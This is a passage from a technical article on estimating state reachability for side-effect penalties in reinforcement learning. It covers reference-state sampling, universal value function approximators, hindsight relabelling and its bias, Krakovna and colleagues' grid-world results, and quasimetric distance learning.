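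A model trained on unweighted records has the same bias as the store, and can reinforce it. If the agent practises reaching the generated goals, its attempts become the next training data, and the model learns mostly what it already produces. *Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) counters this with a second network that gives more weight to states the model represents poorly. Its agents covered more of the state space in mazes and in robot tasks with walls to get around.

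### Keeping or replacing the sample

With a fixed set of reference states, the penalty for a given state never changes, which makes it easier to learn. But any side effect the set misses is never penalized. Suppose there are 1,000 different ways to cut off 5% of the targets. A set of ten reference states would miss about 600 of those ways on average, and a set of 100 would miss about 6.

An agent that searches through many possible outcomes will tend to find the ones that the set of reference states misses, so the estimate has to be accurate for all of them at once. Keeping the error below 0.05 for every one of a million pairs of current and baseline states, with 95% probability, takes about 3,500 draws, compared with 738 for a single pair. The number of draws stays manageable because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

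Drawing new reference states at every step leaves no permanent gaps, but it makes the penalty noisy. With ten draws, the penalty for breaking a vase that is whole in half of all targets has a standard deviation of 0.16 around its true value of 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues drew only ten new goals each time they estimated the reward, but they trained for at least 50,000 episodes in most of their grid worlds, so the errors could average out. A compromise is to draw a new set for each episode, as Huang and colleagues did with their landmarks. The penalty is then consistent within an episode, and an agent that cannot see which states were drawn has to plan for the average.

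Refreshing the store from the agent's own recent experience also risks letting the agent's behaviour gradually change the standard that the penalty applies to it. After the robot breaks the vase, for example, every new state in the store has a broken vase. Reference states drawn from a simulator, or from a store that the designer froze before the task began, do not drift this way.

### End states of learned skills

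When Krakovna and colleagues suggested representative states in 2018, they had a particular source in mind. The agent could learn a set of policies for reaching distinct states, as in *Variational Intrinsic Control* by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016). In that method, the agent picks one of N skills at random, follows it, and stops in some final state. A second network then guesses from the final state which skill the agent was using. The agent's reward is

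r = log q(skill | final state) − log p(skill)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct skill, and p is the probability of picking it, here 1/N. Two skills that end in the same place are impossible to tell apart and earn little, so training pushes them towards different places. In a grid world where random shoves disturbed one move in five, 30 skills learned to end in 30 distinct small areas.

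These end states have two advantages as reference states. Each comes with a policy for reaching it, and finding such a policy is a large part of estimating reachability. They also differ only in ways that the agent can control, so a sample of them would not be filled with different arrangements of air molecules. Gregor and colleagues tested a version of the method on pairs of handwritten digits, where the agent could change which digits appeared but not the handwriting. There were 3.6 billion possible images, but the agent learned to distinguish about 100 outcomes, one for each pair of digits.

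Learned skills may cover only a few of the reachable states. In an example from *CIC* (2022), four skills on a 10-by-10 grid can earn the maximum reward by moving to the four neighbouring squares and ignoring the other 96. Adding skills is not enough to fix this. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with N skills and even with perfect estimates, a familiar state can earn up to log N, while a new state earns 0. In a maze with narrow passages, most of the skills stayed in the first room and went no further than an untrained policy. Gregor and colleagues had also noticed that skills tended not to enter new regions. A second version of their algorithm learned to pass through the doors of a four-room grid world and end almost uniformly across the squares within range. More recent methods reward skills for ending far apart, which *Group-Invariant Unsupervised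 Skill Discovery* (2026) credits with broader exploration.

The skills also depend on where the agent starts. Campos and colleagues trained agents in two identical corridors, one starting in the middle and the other at the left, and the standard methods learned completely different skills from the two starting positions. So for a side-effect penalty, the agent must learn the skills before it causes any damage. If it learns them after breaking the vase, every end state has a broken vase, and the penalty is 0.

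Campos and colleagues' remedy is to fix a distribution of states first and then learn skills that cover it. This worked in a simple maze with states the agent gathered by exploring. In a maze with narrow passages, exploration failed, and they had to supply uniformly drawn states. A designer who has such states can use them directly as reference states.

### Counting reachable states

Gregor and colleagues' method also produces a single number for each state, called empowerment, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reliably reach. In a 6-by-6 grid world with three movable blocks, empowerment was 7.1, or about 1,200 states. A penalty on lost empowerment would need no reference states.

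Krakovna and colleagues considered this and rejected it, because a total can stay the same when the agent loses access to some states and gains access to others. Suppose the agent takes the sushi off the conveyor belt, destroys it, and puts a vase in its place. It can no longer reach any state with the sushi, but it can now reach a similar number with the vase. Its empowerment can therefore stay the same, in which case it receives no penalty for destroying the sushi. The earlier example with two vases involved the same kind of exchange.

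Estimating the total from reference states does not avoid this. The change in the share of reachable states is

(1/K) · Σ_k (R(b; y_k) − R(s; y_k)) = average loss − average gain

If 40 of 100 reference states become unreachable and 40 others become reachable, a penalty based on the number of reachable states is 0, while the relative reachability penalty is 0.4. If 60 others become reachable instead, the count-based penalty is −0.2, so the agent would earn a bonus. Both calculations use the same 200 reachability values, so counting saves no computation.

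## Estimating reachability with goal-conditioned value functions

A penalty with 100 reference states needs 200 reachability values at every step. In a continuous room, a table can't store a value for every pair of states, so the robot needs a function that estimates R(x; y) for any two states, including pairs it has never encountered. The reachability of y is the value function of the task "get to y", so one candidate is a goal-conditioned value function, which takes both a state and a goal as input. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) built such functions from neural networks in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, and researchers now usually call them UVFAs.

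### Two networks and one score

In the version that matters here, one network turns the current state s into an embedding φ(s), a short list of numbers, and another turns the goal g into an embedding ψ(g). The score is their dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A sigmoid function then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

R̂(s; g) = σ(φ(s) · ψ(g)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

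Evaluating this takes little compute. The designer can compute the embeddings of 100 fixed reference states once. Each step then takes one pass through the state network for the current state, one for the baseline state, and 200 dot products.

A short embedding can encode reachability among many states. Suppose the state records only which of n vases are broken, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. A goal g is unreachable from s exactly when some vase is broken in s and whole in g. Let φ(s) be a 1 followed by one entry per vase, 1 if it is broken and 0 if it is whole. Let ψ(g) be 10 followed by one entry per vase, −20 if it is whole and 0 if it is broken. The score is 10 for every reachable goal and −10 or less for every other, and the sigmoid turns these into 0.99995 and at most 0.00005. With ten vases, eleven numbers per state replace a table of about a million pairs. Training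 may find a worse solution.

Schaul and colleagues point out that one network can embed both states and goals if getting from any state to another takes as long as getting back. A side-effect penalty cannot use a shared network, because the dot product of the embeddings would be the same in both directions, and mending a vase would seem as easy as breaking it.

"Universal Value Function Approximators" also tests how much detail a UVFA needs by filling a table with true values for a small maze and compressing it into embeddings of different lengths. Policies based on the compressed values were already optimal with short embeddings, while the error in the values kept falling as the embeddings got longer. A goal-reaching agent only needs to know which action is best, but the side-effect penalty uses the values themselves. If a network's values for one goal are all half the true values, the agent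 still takes the best route there, but the penalty for losing that goal is half what it should be.

### One update for several goals

In practice nobody has the true values, so the network has to learn from the agent's own steps. Write Q(x, a; g) for the estimated reachability of g if the agent takes action a in state x. The estimate R̂(x; g) is the largest of these over all actions, or 1 if x is already the goal. Suppose the agent takes action a in x and lands in y. For each of several sampled goals g, the update computes a target:

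target = γ if y = g, and otherwise γ · max over actions b of Q(y, b; g)

It then changes the network's weights to bring Q(x, a; g) closer to the target. This update uses the recursive form of reachability but replaces the sum over possible next states with a single observed outcome.

Suppose the robot has just rolled into the vase and broken it, with γ = 0.95. The table shows updates for three sampled goals. Each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its target. The numbers are invented.

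| Goal | Best estimate from y | Target | Old estimate at x | New estimate at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state y itself | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.635 |
| Robot at far wall, vase broken | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.40 | 0.408 |
| Robot at start, vase whole | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.45 | 0.434 |

Only the first target contains a fact about the world. The others come from the network's own estimates at y, which is called bootstrapping. The true value in the last row is 0, since nobody can mend the vase, but the update is computed without that information and moves the estimate towards 0.285.

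Each transition updates the value estimates for all the sampled goals, whatever goal the robot was pursuing at the time. The exact table from the 2018 paper extracts more information from each transition, because its shortest-path update joins whole chains of transitions at once. Bootstrapping, by contrast, carries information back one step per update, except where the network happens to generalise.

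### Rare goal rewards and hindsight relabelling

If the designer draws goals at random from a large environment, the robot almost never reaches one. In the room with 160,000 states, the chance that a step ends in one of ten random goals is about 1 in 16,000. With a movable vase, it is 1 in 160 million. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) shows that in a continuous, noisy environment with n dimensions, the chance of reaching a goal within a tolerance ε is proportional to ε^n. A tolerance ten times tighter therefore makes success ten times rarer in one dimension and a million times rarer in six. In the paper's experiment, a UVFA could no longer learn in six dimensions.

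This failure is easy to overlook when the value function is used for a penalty. If no training target includes an actual arrival at the goal, each target is γ times an existing estimate, and repeated updates shrink all the estimates towards 0. Every goal then looks unreachable from both the current state and the baseline state, so the difference between them is 0 and the agent receives no penalty for any damage.

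Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, solved the problem for goal-reaching agents by changing the goal after the fact. *Hindsight Experience Replay* explains the idea with a missed shot, which would have scored if the net had been further to the right. For the robot, the procedure looks like this:

1. The robot sets out for the far wall but ends up at the window, and the agent stores every transition of the episode.
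2. The algorithm picks one transition, from x to y, and a state that the robot reached at that point or later in the episode, such as the final one at the window.
3. It runs the Bellman update on that transition as if the later state had been the goal all along. If y is that state, the target is γ.

Every episode now includes reaching a goal, since the robot always ends up somewhere. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) lists four choices for the goal: the last state of the episode, a random later state, any state from the same episode, or any state visited so far. According to *ACDER* (2020), random later states did best in the original experiments, with four or eight extra goals for each transition. The technique is still in use, and *GCHR* (2025) builds on it.

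Relabelling can also introduce an error. In the earlier example, a robot can try to glue a broken vase, but only one attempt in ten succeeds and the others ruin the vase for good. Relabelling treats a successful attempt as reaching the goal "mended vase" and a failed one as reaching the goal "ruined vase", so failures rarely lower the estimate for "mended vase". Suppose each attempt ends its episode, four updates in five use the final state as the goal, and the fifth uses one of 100 equally likely goals. The estimate then settles at about 0.98 · γ, when the true value is 0.1 · γ. An agent with this estimate receives almost no penalty for breaking the vase.

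*Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the error to the sampling, which has the same effect as making the environment more likely to lead to the goal than it really is. This makes risky repairs look easier than they are. Blier and Ollivier take an arbitrary finite environment and add an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. They prove that relabelling always overestimates the value of this action, and in their experiment the agent learned to choose it every time.

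Relabelling is provably unbiased in deterministic environments, but the proof assumes that the agent can reach every goal from every state. A world with breakable vases violates that assumption, and relabelled records contain no examples of unreachable goals.

*USHER* (2022) corrects the bias by reweighting the relabelled samples, which led to more successes in a range of stochastic environments. Blier and Ollivier's own algorithm needs no relabelling. At each step, it raises the estimate for the agent's current state and separately runs a bootstrapped update for a goal sampled independently of what happened. It has higher variance than relabelling, and it learns a density, whose values are hard to compare across goals.

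### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 experiment is the closest test of a UVFA in a reachability penalty. The bonus for staying able to complete future tasks works as follows. Once the agent's current task ends, a hypothetical task begins in whatever state the agent has left behind, with a random goal state y. A second, imaginary agent starts from the baseline state and heads for the same goal. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward comes when both are there. If the two trips take N_s and N_b steps, the value of the future task is

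V(s, b; y) = E[γ^max(N_s, N_b)]

The waiting rule keeps the agent from benefiting by doing better than the baseline. If a customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the imaginary agent never reaches any goal in which that dish is on the belt, so the real agent gains nothing by taking it.

In a deterministic world, both trips have fixed lengths, and the formula turns into relative reachability in two steps. The longer trip has the smaller reachability, so

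V(s, b; y) = min(R(s; y), R(b; y)) = R(b; y) − max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

If y has a reachability of 0.9 from the baseline state and 0.5 from the current state, the value is 0.5, which is 0.9 minus a loss of 0.4. Averaging over all goals gives

average of V = average of R(b; y) − d(s; b)

where d is the relative reachability penalty. If the baseline runs from the start of the episode, the baseline state at each time step is the same whatever the agent has done. The agent cannot influence the first term, and maximising the bonus means minimising d.

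The two methods also have to weight their terms in the same way. The 2020 experiment multiplied the bonus by 1 − γ at every step except the last, treating γ as the chance that the current task continues. The 2018 experiments applied the full penalty at every step, which gives a penalised agent an extra reason to finish quickly. This weight is a separate setting in DeepMind's *Side effects penalties*, the code for both papers.

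The equivalence fails if the baseline is stepwise, meaning the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing for only the latest step. This state depends on the agent's earlier actions, and so does the average of R(b; y). Once the agent has taken the sushi off the belt, doing nothing leaves the dish where it is, so all the goals involving it stay reachable in every later baseline. The bonus is higher for the rest of the episode than if the customer had eaten the sushi. A relative reachability penalty with the same stepwise baseline contains only the difference d, so it does not reward taking the sushi off the belt.

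Krakovna and colleagues had another reason to prefer a baseline that runs from the start. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and an open door lets in wind that will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so a stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door behind it.

The equivalence also fails when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent can reach a goal with probability 1/2 from either state, and there is no discounting. The relative loss is 0. The future-task value is 1/4, because the real agent and the baseline agent must both reach the goal, and their successes are independent. If the real agent makes its own success certain, the value rises to 1/2, so the agent is rewarded for improving on the baseline, which the waiting rule was meant to prevent. Krakovna said on AXRP that she had no satisfactory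 fix for the stochastic case.

### Four grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in four types of deterministic grid world, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put.

- **Sushi** tests for interference. The agent should walk to its goal and leave the dish on the conveyor belt for the customer.
- **Vase** has a vase on the shortest path to the goal and a longer path around it.
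- **Box** is the earlier puzzle with a box that can get stuck in a corner.
- **Soko-coin** has two or three boxes and as many coins. The agent has to collect all the coins, and it can get to them faster by pushing boxes into places it cannot move them out of. Coins vanish on collection, so the task itself is irreversible.

One group of agents used exact reachability values and another used a UVFA. Each of the UVFA's two networks had one hidden layer of 30 units and produced an embedding of five numbers, sizes chosen by a search over 45 combinations. After each step, the agent ran the Bellman update for ten goals drawn from its store of 100 visited states. A state not in the store replaced a random stored one with probability 0.01.

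This way of picking goals resembles hindsight relabelling with any state visited so far. It deals with rare rewards because the goals are states the agent visits. If a step ends in a stored state, that state has a 1 in 10 chance of being among the sampled goals. Since the draw does not depend on the step's outcome, it also avoids most of the bias towards lucky outcomes. The method works less well when the agent seldom returns to the same state, and in a continuous room the agent never returns to exactly the same state.

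Only the reachability estimates came from a network. DeepMind describes the agent in its code as a tabular Q-learning agent, so the agent kept its action values in a table with an entry for every state it visited.

The table shows the average number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the other worlds) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents no longer explored. "Reversibility" is a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The last four columns are for agents with the future-task reward.

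| World | No extra reward | Reversibility | Exact, no baseline | Exact, with baseline | UVFA, no baseline | UVFA, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | out of memory | out of memory | 1.04 ± 0.12 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

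With the baseline, the exact agents behaved perfectly wherever they could run. Compared with agents given no extra reward, the UVFA agents caused 88% fewer side effects in Vase, 78% fewer in Box, 73% fewer in Soko-coin-2 and 65% fewer in Soko-coin-3. The approximation kept most of the benefit, including in the one world too big for the exact method, but did worse as the worlds got more complicated.

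The margins of error suggest that the average of 0.12 comes from a few trained agents that break the vase every time, rather than from every agent breaking it now and then. If 6 of the 50 training runs ended with an agent that always breaks the vase and 44 with one that never does, the mean would be 0.12 and its standard error 0.05, as in the table. For Box, 11 runs out of 50 whose agent always causes the side effect would also match both figures. This is an inference from rounded numbers, but it is plausible in a deterministic world, where an agent that has stopped exploring tends to repeat the same route. If it is right, a designer who trains one agent has about a one in eight chance of getting one that always breaks the vase. In Sushi, the margin of error is too small for an all-or-nothing pattern, so a larger number of agents must have interfered occasionally.

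The gap between the exact and UVFA agents is not purely the network's fault, because other settings differed:

| Setting | Exact agents | UVFA agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Episodes in Soko-coin | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Episodes elsewhere | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Choice of β | highest value that still earned the full task reward | highest value that still earned at least 90% of it |
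| Training runs | 10 | 50 |

Detours reduce the discounted task reward more at the lower discount factor. Two extra steps reduce it by 10% at γ = 0.95 and 2% at γ = 0.99. The UVFA agents were also at a disadvantage in Soko-coin-2 because they had fewer episodes. The looser rule for β probably helped them, since it allows a larger weight on future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues did not report results for exact agents with the UVFA agents' settings, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap each difference explains.

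### Errors that feed on themselves

The network in this experiment also has different initial estimates from the exact table. The table begins with zeros and fills in routes as the agent finds them. A sigmoid network with small starting weights gives nearly every pair of states a reachability of about 0.5, including the impossible transition from a broken vase to a whole one. Bootstrapping has to bring that estimate down to 0, and each round of updates only multiplies it by γ. If nothing interferes, getting from 0.5 to below 0.01 takes 77 rounds at γ = 0.95 and about 390 at γ = 0.99. Until then, the network's estimates show false reachability, meaning that they treat a state as reachable when it is not, and the penalty for breaking the vase is too low.

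Small errors also accumulate. Suppose the network's limited precision adds 0.01 to each update for an unreachable goal. The estimate then settles at 0.01/(1 − γ), the solution of Q = γ · Q + 0.01. This is 0.2 for γ = 0.95 and 1 for γ = 0.99. At 1, the state with the vase intact would look as reachable as if the robot were already in it. Schaul and colleagues warn that bootstrapping tends to be unstable when a network also has to generalise over goals. They got it to work with a score based on the distance between the embeddings, and mention much smaller learning rates as another remedy.

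Maximisation biases the value estimates upwards. The target uses the largest estimate among the available actions, and the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If five actions all have a true value of 0.5, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest estimate averages 0.56. The next update uses this value as its target, so the overestimate spreads to earlier states.

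This bias is worst for unreachable goals, which matter most to the penalty. When a goal is reachable, one action usually leads towards it and the others lead away, so the maximum mostly selects the right action and noise matters less. When a goal is unreachable, no action is better than another, so the maximum selects whichever estimate is highest because of noise. At γ = 0.95, discounting lowers the estimates by 5% per round, so they stop falling once the best action's estimate exceeds the average by just over 5%. For example, a goal state with the vase intact might have a reachability of 0.60 from the baseline state, which the network estimates as 0.62. After the vase breaks, the true value is 0, but the network estimates 0.15. The estimated loss of reachability is therefore 0.47 instead of 0.60.

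A designer could try to push the estimates down. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for robots that have to reach a target without entering an unsafe region. It subtracts a constant in each update, so that in theory the learned value never exceeds the true one. Underestimating reachability from the current state makes the penalty larger, which is cautious, but underestimating it from the baseline state makes the penalty smaller, because the agent then seems to have had less to lose. A cautious penalty would need a low estimate for the current state and a high estimate for the baseline state.

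### Goals the network has not practised

A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is useful because it can estimate values for goals it never trained on. Schaul and colleagues gave a network the true values for a random half of all goals in a small maze, and the network produced useful policies for the other half. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they trained a UVFA with 29 pellets as goals, and its value maps for five other pellets looked similar to maps learned directly for those five.

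Both tests scattered the training goals among the test goals. When the training goals were all in three rooms of a four-room maze and the test goals were in the fourth, the policies scored 24%, on a scale where random moves score 0% and the best possible policy scores 100%. They scored this low even though the network was trained on true values and its training data included starting points in the fourth room. The robot's storeroom is a similar case. If few of the stored goals come from the storeroom, the network's estimate of the room's reachability will be a guess, and the penalty for blocking the door depends on that estimate.

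Interpolation can give wrong estimates even among familiar goals, because a network tends to give similar inputs similar values. The same room with a whole or broken vase may differ in only one input out of hundreds. After the vase breaks, every broken-vase goal nearby is easy to reach, which raises the estimates for the similar but unreachable whole-vase goals. Estimates can also be too low for reachable goals that are close to many unreachable ones. The network in Krakovna and colleagues' experiment had little capacity for such distinctions with five numbers per embedding, although their search also included embeddings of 10 and 50 numbers.

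### Short horizons

A perfectly trained network would still give low values to distant goals, because the discount factor is part of the definition of reachability. The table shows R for a goal that the agent is certain to reach after a given number of steps.

| Steps to the goal | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
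| 500 | below 10⁻¹¹ | 0.007 | 0.61 |

The UVFA agents use a discount factor of 0.95, so a state 100 steps away has a reachability of 0.95^100 = 0.006 and looks unreachable before the agent has done anything. Suppose the storeroom holds a quarter of all reference states and is 100 steps away. The penalty for permanently blocking it is 0.0015 at γ = 0.95 and 0.09 at γ = 0.99. The smaller penalty would be lost in the network's errors, and an agent could cut off distant places with almost no penalty. Multiplying β by 60 would restore the penalty for the storeroom, but it would also multiply the penalty for every small delay near the agent by 60, and the agent might then stop moving.

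This problem didn't show up in the grid worlds because they were small. A real robot may choose ten actions a second, so 100 steps take only ten seconds. Moving γ closer to 1 would let the penalty account for more distant damage, but it would also make the estimates harder to learn, because bootstrapping can multiply a constant error by 1/(1 − γ). That factor is 20 at γ = 0.95, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999.

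### Work since 2020

Krakovna and colleagues listed a more reliable UVFA as future work. No experiment between 2021 and late 2026 appears to have used a UVFA to estimate a reachability penalty, but some papers have developed the theory. *Be Considerate* (2021) shows that the undiscounted future-task reward without a baseline is a special case of a broader family of rewards based on future value, and *Low impact agency* (2023) places relative reachability and attainable utility preservation in a common framework.

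Later experiments on side effects have mostly estimated values in other ways. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) returned to box-pushing grid worlds and used tabular methods, because the worlds were small enough to solve exactly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies attainable utility preservation to the larger game SafeLife. It mentions UVFAs as a possibility but trains a separate network for each value function, which is practical because one auxiliary reward was enough. A reachability penalty with 100 reference states would need 100 such networks. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does not measure reachability, but penalises an action when its estimated value in imagined situations is lower than that of doing nothing.

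A related question in research on UVFAs is whether an agent can recognize tasks it cannot complete. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) tests this in a grid world, where an agent receives six tasks, any of which may be unattainable from its starting position, and can reject four of them before it begins. The agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, some of it from agents that were good at certain tasks and poor at others. In preliminary experiments, two standard methods for making value estimates more pessimistic showed no benefit.

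## Estimating reachability with learned distances and classifiers

Most of a UVFA's training targets come from its own earlier estimates, but recorded experience also contains direct evidence about reachability. If the robot was at the door at step 40 and at the window at step 52, it can get from the door to the window in 12 steps. Different networks learn from these time gaps to predict whether two observations lie within a certain number of steps of each other, whether one state tends to follow another, or how long the trip takes.

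### Within k steps

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, trained a yes-or-no classifier for agents exploring 3D mazes. The agent earns a bonus for camera images that would take more than a few steps to reach from any image in its memory. One part of the network turns each image into an embedding, and another part takes two embeddings and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The training pairs come from the agent's own record:

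- Two images at most k steps apart are a positive example.
- Two images further apart than a set multiple of k are a negative example.
- Pairs in between stay out of the training data, which leaves a clear gap between the groups.

In random mazes with distant goals worth 10 points each, agents averaged up to 40.5 points per episode with this bonus and 8.6 without it.

The labels have a serious flaw for a side-effect penalty because they depend on how far apart the two images are but not on which came first. The images from just before and just after the robot hits the vase are one step apart, so they form a positive example in either order. A network trained on such pairs learns that a whole vase can be reached from a broken one within k steps, and the penalty for breaking the vase almost disappears. A designer can fix this by counting only later images as reachable. The designer must also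 cut the record wherever the simulator resets, or the network will learn that a broken vase can become whole again.

A single threshold also treats a place 10 steps beyond it and a place 1,000 steps beyond it alike. As with a low discount factor, the robot can block a storeroom more than k steps away at no cost. Estimates for every threshold would together give the discounted value for a policy:

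E[γ^N] = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · P(N ≤ k)

This formula needs the true probability of arriving within k steps, but the classifier estimates the probability that a pair came from the positive group. That estimate depends on the mix of training pairs and on how the agent moved while collecting them. In one of Savinov and colleagues' two set-ups, the agent moved at random.

Isolated errors are less of a problem. Savinov and colleagues found that the highest score over all stored images was prone to outliers, so they used the 90th percentile instead. But a penalty averages over its reference states, so one wrong score among 100 shifts the result by at most 0.01.

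### Classifying future states

C-learning, a method from 2021, drops the threshold. Its classifier receives a state s and a candidate g, and estimates whether g came from the future of s or from the record at large. For a positive example, the algorithm picks a state K steps after s, where K is random and each further step has probability γ. For a negative example, it picks g from anywhere in the record. With equal numbers of both, the best possible output is

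c = p_γ(g | s) / (p_γ(g | s) + p(g))

where p_γ is the density of future states from the earlier discussion of continuous environments, and p(g) is the density of g in the record. Rearranging gives a density ratio:

c / (1 − c) = p_γ(g | s) / p(g)

An output of 0.8 means that g is four times as dense in the future of s as in the record overall. Contrastive learning estimates the same ratio without bootstrapping, by training a network to match each starting state in a batch with the later state that followed it. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the best score for a pair is the logarithm of this ratio, up to a constant.

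The ratio is a poor stand-in for reachability because it depends on how often the record visits g. If the storeroom's states are a hundred times rarer in the record than the corridor's, the same future density gives a ratio a hundred times larger. Myers and colleagues remove p(g) by comparing two ratios for the same g, one starting from s and one starting from g itself. The result is their successor distance:

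d(s, g) = min over policies of log [ p_γ(g | g) / p_γ(g | s) ]

With a finite number of states, this is reachability on a logarithmic scale. To be at g, the agent must first arrive there, after N steps. From then on, its future is the same as if it had started at g. For any policy that depends only on the current state, therefore,

p_γ(g | s) = E[γ^N] · p_γ(g | g)

and the best policy gives e^(−d(s, g)) = R(s; g).

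Dividing by p_γ(g | g) also solves the earlier conveyor belt problem. The dish's density at the target is (1 − γ) · γ^N and p_γ(g | g) is 1 − γ, so the ratio is γ^N, as it should be.

In a continuous room, the exact formula breaks down because p_γ(g | g), the density at g when the agent starts there, is infinite, while the density at g from any other starting point is usually finite. A trained network still gives finite distances because it treats nearby states alike. In effect, it applies a tolerance that nobody chose, and it may not distinguish a room with a broken vase from the same room with the vase intact.

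### Distances with a direction

*Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (2022) notes that people usually model distances as symmetric, although getting from one state to another rarely takes the same effort as getting back. The vase is an extreme case because it can be broken in one step but never mended. A quasimetric can represent this asymmetry. It is 0 from any state to itself and obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), but d(x, y) can differ from d(y, x).

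Quasimetric networks have these properties built in. One design, the metric residual network, embeds both states and adds two parts:

d(x, y) = max over i of max(0, h_i(x) − h_i(y)) + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖

Here h and g are learned embeddings. The first part counts only decreases in the entries of h, and the second is a symmetric distance. Suppose one entry of h is 1,000 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is whole, and the symmetric part adds 1. The distance from whole to broken is then 1, and the distance back is 1,001. With γ = 0.99, the reachability is 0.99 from whole to broken and 0.00004 from broken to whole.

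The triangle inequality lets the network combine trips recorded separately. If the record contains trips from the door to the table and from the table to the window, the distance from the door to the window cannot exceed the sum of their lengths. In terms of reachability, this is R(x; z) ≥ R(x; y) · R(y; z), the rule behind the shortest-path update in the 2018 reachability table. A quasimetric network satisfies this rule from the start, without the entry-by-entry updates that the 2018 method needed.

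Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, use this to find shortest routes without bootstrapping. When every step costs 1, their method, quasimetric RL (QRL), trains the network to

maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states, subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

They compare this to two objects joined by several chains. When someone pulls the objects apart, the shortest chain goes taut, and the distance between the objects then equals its length. Similarly, the triangle inequality keeps d(s, g) from exceeding the length of any recorded route, and the maximisation raises it to the length of the shortest one.

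If no recorded route leads from a broken vase to a whole one, training keeps increasing the learned distance from the first state to the second. A penalty based on that distance can then discourage breaking the vase. Wang and colleagues give less weight to distances that are already large, which slows the increase. However, the distance also grows when a route exists but was never recorded. If the robot could push a chair back into place but has never tried, the penalty for moving the chair is too high.

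This scheme would fail with a symmetric distance. Because a recorded step breaks the vase, the distance from whole to broken must be at most 1, and by symmetry so must the distance from broken to whole. The whole vase would then have a reachability of at least 0.99 from the broken one.

Tests of goal-reaching can miss this failure. Wang and colleagues trained QRL with a quasimetric and with a symmetric distance on MountainCar, a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. Both versions scored about 96 out of 100 at reaching the hilltop, but when the car had to reach nine different states, the quasimetric scored 86 and the symmetric distance 73. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a symmetric distance helps value learning in some tasks. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025), however, lists symmetry as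 a limitation of earlier work, because the fewest actions needed to get somewhere may differ from the fewest needed to get back.

### Turning steps into reachability

In a deterministic world, reachability is R = γ^d, where d is the number of steps on the shortest route. Small errors in d have little effect on R. With γ = 0.99, an error of one step changes R by at most 0.01, and by less for distant goals. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned distance exceeds the cost of each recorded step by at most a small ε, then with high probability it matches the true distance up to a factor of about 1 + ε. With ε = 0.05, a goal 100 steps away could appear 105 steps away, which would lower its estimated reachability from 0.37 to 0.35.

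In a random world, the number of steps N varies, and a single distance has to summarise it. The obvious summary is the average, but

E[γ^N] ≥ γ^E[N]

because γ^N flattens out as N grows. A few very long trips raise the average number of steps a lot and hardly lower the average of γ^N. Another summary is the shortest trip on record, which is what QRL finds, since it assumes a deterministic world. The table compares both with the true value for γ = 0.99.

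| Outcome of the best policy | True reachability | From the average number of steps | From the shortest recorded trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 steps | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 or 1,000 steps, equally likely | 0.45 | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| 1 step with probability 0.5, otherwise never | 0.495 | 0 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the true reachability is 0.5 · γ. The average number of steps is infinite if there is any chance of never arriving, so the implied reachability is 0.

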